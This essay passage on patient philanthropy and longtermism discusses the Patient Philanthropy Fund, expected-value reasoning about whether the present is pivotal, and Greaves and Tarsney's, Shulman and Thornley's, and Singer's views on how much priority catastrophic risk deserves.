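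The Patient Philanthropy Fund had about $3.2 million by 2026, according to Founders Pledge's page on the fund. It makes one small grant a year to keep its procedures working. In September 2025 it gave $5,393, less than 0.2% of the fund, to METR for measuring the abilities of AI systems. Its four yearly grants since 2022 total about $12,000. Founders Pledge called 2025 "a quiet year" and presented this as the strategy working as intended.

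The fund is due to adopt a broader investment strategy at $10 million and to become an independent charity at $100 million. With a 7% return and no new donations, it would take about 17 years to reach $10 million and 51 years to reach $100 million, so for now its growth depends mainly on donors.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund has received modest support from donors, and funds that spend sooner are much more active. Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks made $1.67 million in grants in 2025, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). That is about 300 times as much as the patient fund gave. Founders Pledge reports that its climate team, which is committed to spending donations quickly, disbursed nearly $40 million that year. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, no longer recommends the patient fund. According to its page *Founders Pledge: Patient Philanthropy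 Fund*, it now includes only charities backed by evaluators it has examined and chosen to rely on, so the change does not reflect a judgement about patience.

Larger foundations also differ in how quickly they spend. The Packard Foundation awarded $322 million in grants in 2025 from assets of $8.8 billion, according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2025). That is about 3.7%, though other charitable spending also counts towards the legal minimum. The Gates Foundation decided in the same year to spend all its money by 2045, which *Models of Philanthropy* (2025) calls the most consequential recent example of its kind. Neither foundation is mainly longtermist, so their choices are weak evidence of whether the present is unusually influential.

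Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that forecasts of advanced AI arriving sooner had led some donors to reconsider patience. It advised those who see AI as more urgent to hedge by giving to both the patient fund and more immediate causes. Diminishing returns are a good reason for a large funder to split its money between the two, but a weaker one for a small donor, whose gift barely changes the value of the next dollar in either place. A small donor who only wants to do the most expected good should give everything to whichever option the break-even test favours, even if the margin is narrow.

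## Deciding how much extra priority follows

The break-even test compares influence now with influence later. A donor who doesn't know whether the present is pivotal may have two very different estimates of each. They can still decide by working out how much good acting now and acting later would do if the present is pivotal and if it isn't, then weighting the results by the probability of each case.

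### Weighing two possible worlds

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 5% chance that the present is pivotal. The table shows how much good a unit of resources would do. The figures for saving already allow for interest and the risk of loss.

| Case | Chance | Good from spending now | Good from saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present is pivotal | 5% | 100 | 1 |
| The present is not pivotal | 95% | 1 | 4 |
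| Expected good | | 5.95 | 3.85 |

The donor should spend now, even though they are 95% confident that saving would turn out better.

The donor should calculate the expected good from each choice and only then divide, which shows that saving is worth about 0.65 times as much as spending. Averaging the ratios from the two cases gives contradictory answers. Saving does a hundredth as much good as spending if the present is pivotal and four times as much if it isn't. The weighted average of these ratios is 3.8, which seems to favor saving, but the weighted average of the opposite ratio, spending divided by saving, is 5.2, which seems to favor spending. The averages conflict because a ratio leaves out how much is at stake. Choosing wrongly loses 99 units of good if the present is pivotal and only 3 if it isn't.

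With these payoffs, spending is better whenever the chance that the present is pivotal exceeds 2.9%, so it can be the better choice even if the present is very probably not pivotal. But if the chance were only 0.1%, a unit spent in the pivotal case would have to do about 3,000 units of good, instead of 100, for spending to be better.

If the donor could find out which case is real before deciding, they would spend in one and save in the other, and the expected result would be 8.8 units. That knowledge would be worth up to about a third of their money. Actual research gives much weaker evidence, and it helps only if it arrives before the opportunity is gone.

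A funder large enough to face diminishing returns should do some of both. If the good done at each time is again proportional to the square root of the amount spent, the funder should choose the share x to spend now that maximises

5.95√x + 3.85√(1 − x)

The best share is 70%, which does 19% more expected good than spending everything. The next table shows how the best share depends on the probability that the present is pivotal.

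| Chance that the present is pivotal | Best choice with linear returns | Best share to spend now with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Save everything | 6% |
| 1% | Save everything | 20% |
| 3% | Spend everything | 51% |
| 5% | Spend everything | 70% |
| 10% | Spend everything | 90% |

A large funder therefore has less need to settle whether the chance is 2% or 4%, because its best plan changes gradually.

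### Small chances of enormous stakes

A chance of 5% is not especially small, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. The reasoning is harder to accept when the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. A one in a million chance that a unit does 10 million units of good adds 10 to its expected value, twice as much as the pivotal case adds in the example. However small the probability, someone can describe stakes large enough to outweigh it. Philosophers call accepting every such calculation "fanaticism", and they have not agreed on an alternative.

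Tiny probabilities can also favour saving, since a fund might survive for thousands of years and grow very large. If the donor in the example adds a one in a million chance that a saved unit will do 10 million units of good, the expected value of saving rises to 13.85 and the decision reverses. The decision then depends on which of two guesses is larger, and there is almost no evidence about either.

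Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, suggest a more cautious approach when probabilities rest on ambiguous evidence: perhaps people should start out fairly confident that any one choice has only an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and let weak arguments change this very little. Uncertainty about a probability alone does not change the decision. A donor who finds it equally plausible that the chance the present is pivotal is 1% or 9% should act as if it were 5%. But if the 5% comes from an argument that is as likely as not to be unsound, and the donor has no other reason to think the present is pivotal, the chance falls to 2.5% and they should save.

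Ignoring all small probabilities would also be a mistake. American government agencies put a value on reducing a person's risk of death by about 1 in 10,000. They can predict roughly how many lives a policy with that effect will save, because it applies to millions of people whose risks are mostly separate. But humanity has only one future, so a donor who bets on a tiny chance of improving it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A chance of a few percent can reasonably decide where the next donation goes if there is some evidence for both the probability and the effect. The case for letting a one in a trillion chance decide is much weaker, because no one could tell it from one in a quadrillion.

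### From a shift at the margin to an overriding claim

The weakest form of extra priority is putting somewhat more money into urgent work than people do now. This requires only that the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. Giving urgent work most of a budget requires that advantage to last as spending grows. It probably will for a foundation that provides 1% of a field's funding, since even doubling its grants would barely change the total, but it may not for a whole society.

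Greaves and Tarsney illustrate this with a simple model. The world spends about 0.001% of its output, or $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. They assume that returns are logarithmic, so an extra dollar does half as much good once total spending doubles. They compare that dollar with one given to someone in extreme poverty, who lives on about $500 a year. If the dollar spent on existential risk now does ten times as much good, the advantage disappears when that spending reaches 0.01% of world output. Giving everyone $500 a year would take about 4% of output. The best division of all output keeps the same proportion, 0.01 to 4, so about 0.25% goes to reducing risk and everyone shares the rest equally. The table gives their results for advantages of 10 and 10,000, and the results for the two advantages in between use the same method.

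| Present advantage over giving to the very poor | Best share of world output for reducing existential risk |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25% |
| 100 times | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 20% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists think the advantage is tenfold or less and others think it is 10,000-fold or more. They call the case for logarithmic returns far from conclusive, so a government cannot use the model to decide how much to spend. But in the model, even a tenfold advantage would justify spending only a tiny part of world output.

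"Minimal and Expansive Longtermism" distinguishes two views. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. This might take less than 2% of world output. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many ways to greatly improve the far future, and that effects on it determine which option is best in nearly every decision. The expansive view also holds that this would probably stay true for decades, even if more than half of world output went to improving the far future. The paper argues that the standard argument for longtermism supports only the minimal view, although the expansive one may be true.

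They find saving for later and settling space plausible additions to work on technological risk. They doubt that faster growth would add much if people only reached the same eventual level of wealth sooner. They are also very uncertain about attempts to improve values and institutions permanently, since people have competed to shape these for thousands of years. Because saving is a plausible option, someone who gives the far future great priority need not conclude that money should be spent now.

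Most decisions don't include the option of working directly on existential risk. A transport minister, for example, can't legally give the transport budget to AI safety research. An expansive longtermist could reply that even the choice of breakfast affects the far future, because a nutritious breakfast makes people more productive, which slightly affects economic growth. Suppose an indirect effect like this is worth a thousandth as much as direct work on existential risk. If direct work is 100 times as valuable as the best near-term project, the indirect effect is worth a tenth of that project and may not matter. If direct work is ten billion times as valuable, the indirect effect is worth ten million such projects, and people should consider the far future even when choosing breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows which multiple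 is closer to the truth.

An overriding claim would allow urgent work to outweigh everything else, including people's rights and their obligations to those close to them. No estimate of the present's influence can establish such a claim without the moral premise that people must always do whatever produces the most good. Greaves and Tarsney point out that someone can agree that an outcome would be best and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about whatever the sacrifice. For example, people who reject a duty to give away 99% of their income don't usually conclude that poverty is morally irrelevant.

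### Who can use the opportunities

Influence also varies between people alive at the same time, so MacAskill proposes applying Trammell's model to each person at each time. The model can then be used to decide whom to give resources to as well as when to use them.

In the example with two possible worlds, suppose a donor without the right knowledge or contacts could do only 3 units of good in the pivotal case instead of 100. Their expected good from spending the money themselves is 1.1, which is less than the 3.85 from saving it. But they could give the money to someone alive now who has both. This would be better than saving even if up to 35% of the money were lost in the transfer, and giving doesn't depend on an institution surviving for centuries.

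Money is easier to transfer than time or legal authority. A nurse can donate to a pandemic research group but may be unable to work for one, and a local official cannot lend their powers to a foreign ministry. Even if the present is highly influential, donating may be the best way for many people to act on that, and people with no money to spare may have no way to do so.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

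Governments may have good reason to act now even if the present is not pivotal. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing disasters, for the sake of its living citizens. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and his 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war, they put the risk of a global catastrophe at 17% or more over the next century and about 1.85% over the next decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

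They list measures such as prototype vaccines, systems that monitor wastewater for new diseases, arms control, and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. The cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. American agencies value each life saved by a small reduction in risk at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay for safety. The lives are therefore worth about $1.27 trillion.
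3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred figures, which include a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Because it uses a discount rate, this calculation already compares the measures with investing the money. At 7%, $400 billion would grow to about $790 billion in ten years, well short of $1.27 trillion. The weakest number is the estimated reduction in risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. On their cautious figures, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the total. If the risk is only a tenth of what they think, the measures would have to remove a third of it to break even.

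Their argument about ordinary pandemics is more secure because it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of human extinction. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures on their list cost less than that. Pandemics this bad happen about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent only one in five of them to achieve that reduction.

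What a private donor should do also depends on government spending, because an extra donation would achieve less if governments paid for the best projects. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall steeply, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of escape reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. A detection system that then halves the chance of destruction after an escape reduces it by only another quarter of a point. They conclude that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on longtermism.

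Some projects would do little for people alive now, such as refuges where a few survivors could later rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists should try to persuade other citizens to value such projects. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on these projects.

Shulman and Thornley would not have governments go beyond what citizens are willing to pay. One common longtermist argument starts from the claim that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They object that this argument "overshoots", because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. But the argument justifies this only if nothing else limits what a government may demand. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think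 the state may demand only limited sacrifices, just as most people who value foreigners' lives equally do not want their government to spend most of its budget on foreign aid.

### Harm in the name of a decisive moment

In *The Hinge of History*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2021) worries about what people might do if they forget those limits. He accepts that choices made now could determine whether life spreads through the galaxy. But he warns that treating extinction as the overriding concern can make every other problem seem almost insignificant, and can seem to justify almost anything that improves humanity's chances of survival. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, and the Nazis used the goal of a Thousand-Year Reich. Singer doesn't suggest that present supporters of the hinge of history idea would accept atrocities, but he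 adds that Marx never imagined that a regime ruling in his name would terrorise its people.

Singer credits the first part of this warning to the critic Phil Torres. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) makes the related complaint that longtermists treat fulfilling humanity's potential as the ultimate aim that everyone must strive for.

Greaves and Tarsney give 10^16 as a typical low estimate of the expected number of future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Critics worry because a person who considered nothing else could use this calculation to defend almost any crime.

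In the comments on a repost of Singer's article, one reader objected that, by his argument, any moral view that ranks some problems above others could serve as an excuse for atrocities, including Singer's own view that billions of farm animals are suffering. The reader added that they had not seen any prominent researcher on existential risk recommend violence. Another reader pointed out that some moral theories forbid committing an atrocity even to prevent a greater one. Someone who holds such a theory can give very high priority to preventing extinction and still refuse to harm innocent people to do so.

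This reply protects people only from those who accept the constraint. Someone who judges acts purely by their results needs practical reasons to refrain, such as the damage that violence does to trust and cooperation. Another reason is the chance of error, since ambition and fear can both make it easy to believe that the moment will not come again. Someone who concludes that this is the decisive moment and that it requires a terrible act is far more likely to be wrong than right.

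Political limits can help where private morality fails. Shulman and Thornley think people may reasonably fear that longtermists with too little accountability would use the state to burden the present generation. They recommend that longtermists commit, privately and publicly, to supporting only government spending justified by cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own moral concerns.

Singer advises reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now. He claims that relieving poverty and improving education are as likely to move things in the right direction as almost anything else. One of the readers found it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as much as targeted work such as AI safety research. The reader is probably right about most poverty programmes, but some projects serve both aims. Greaves and Tarsney cite a proposal to bring every country's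 human and animal health systems up to a minimum international standard. On most of the risk estimates in the proposal, this would save more expected lives per dollar than malaria nets, counting only its effect on the risk of extinction from pandemics.

Singer's warning is compatible with spending much more on these risks. Ord suggested that the world devote 1% of its output to reducing the risk of extinction, about a thousand times what he thought governments were spending in 2020. Singer (2024) writes in *Will humans survive the next 100 years?* that it would be hard to argue that this is too much. In Greaves and Tarsney's model, 1% is the best share if an extra dollar for reducing existential risk currently does about 40 times as much good as a dollar given to the very poor.
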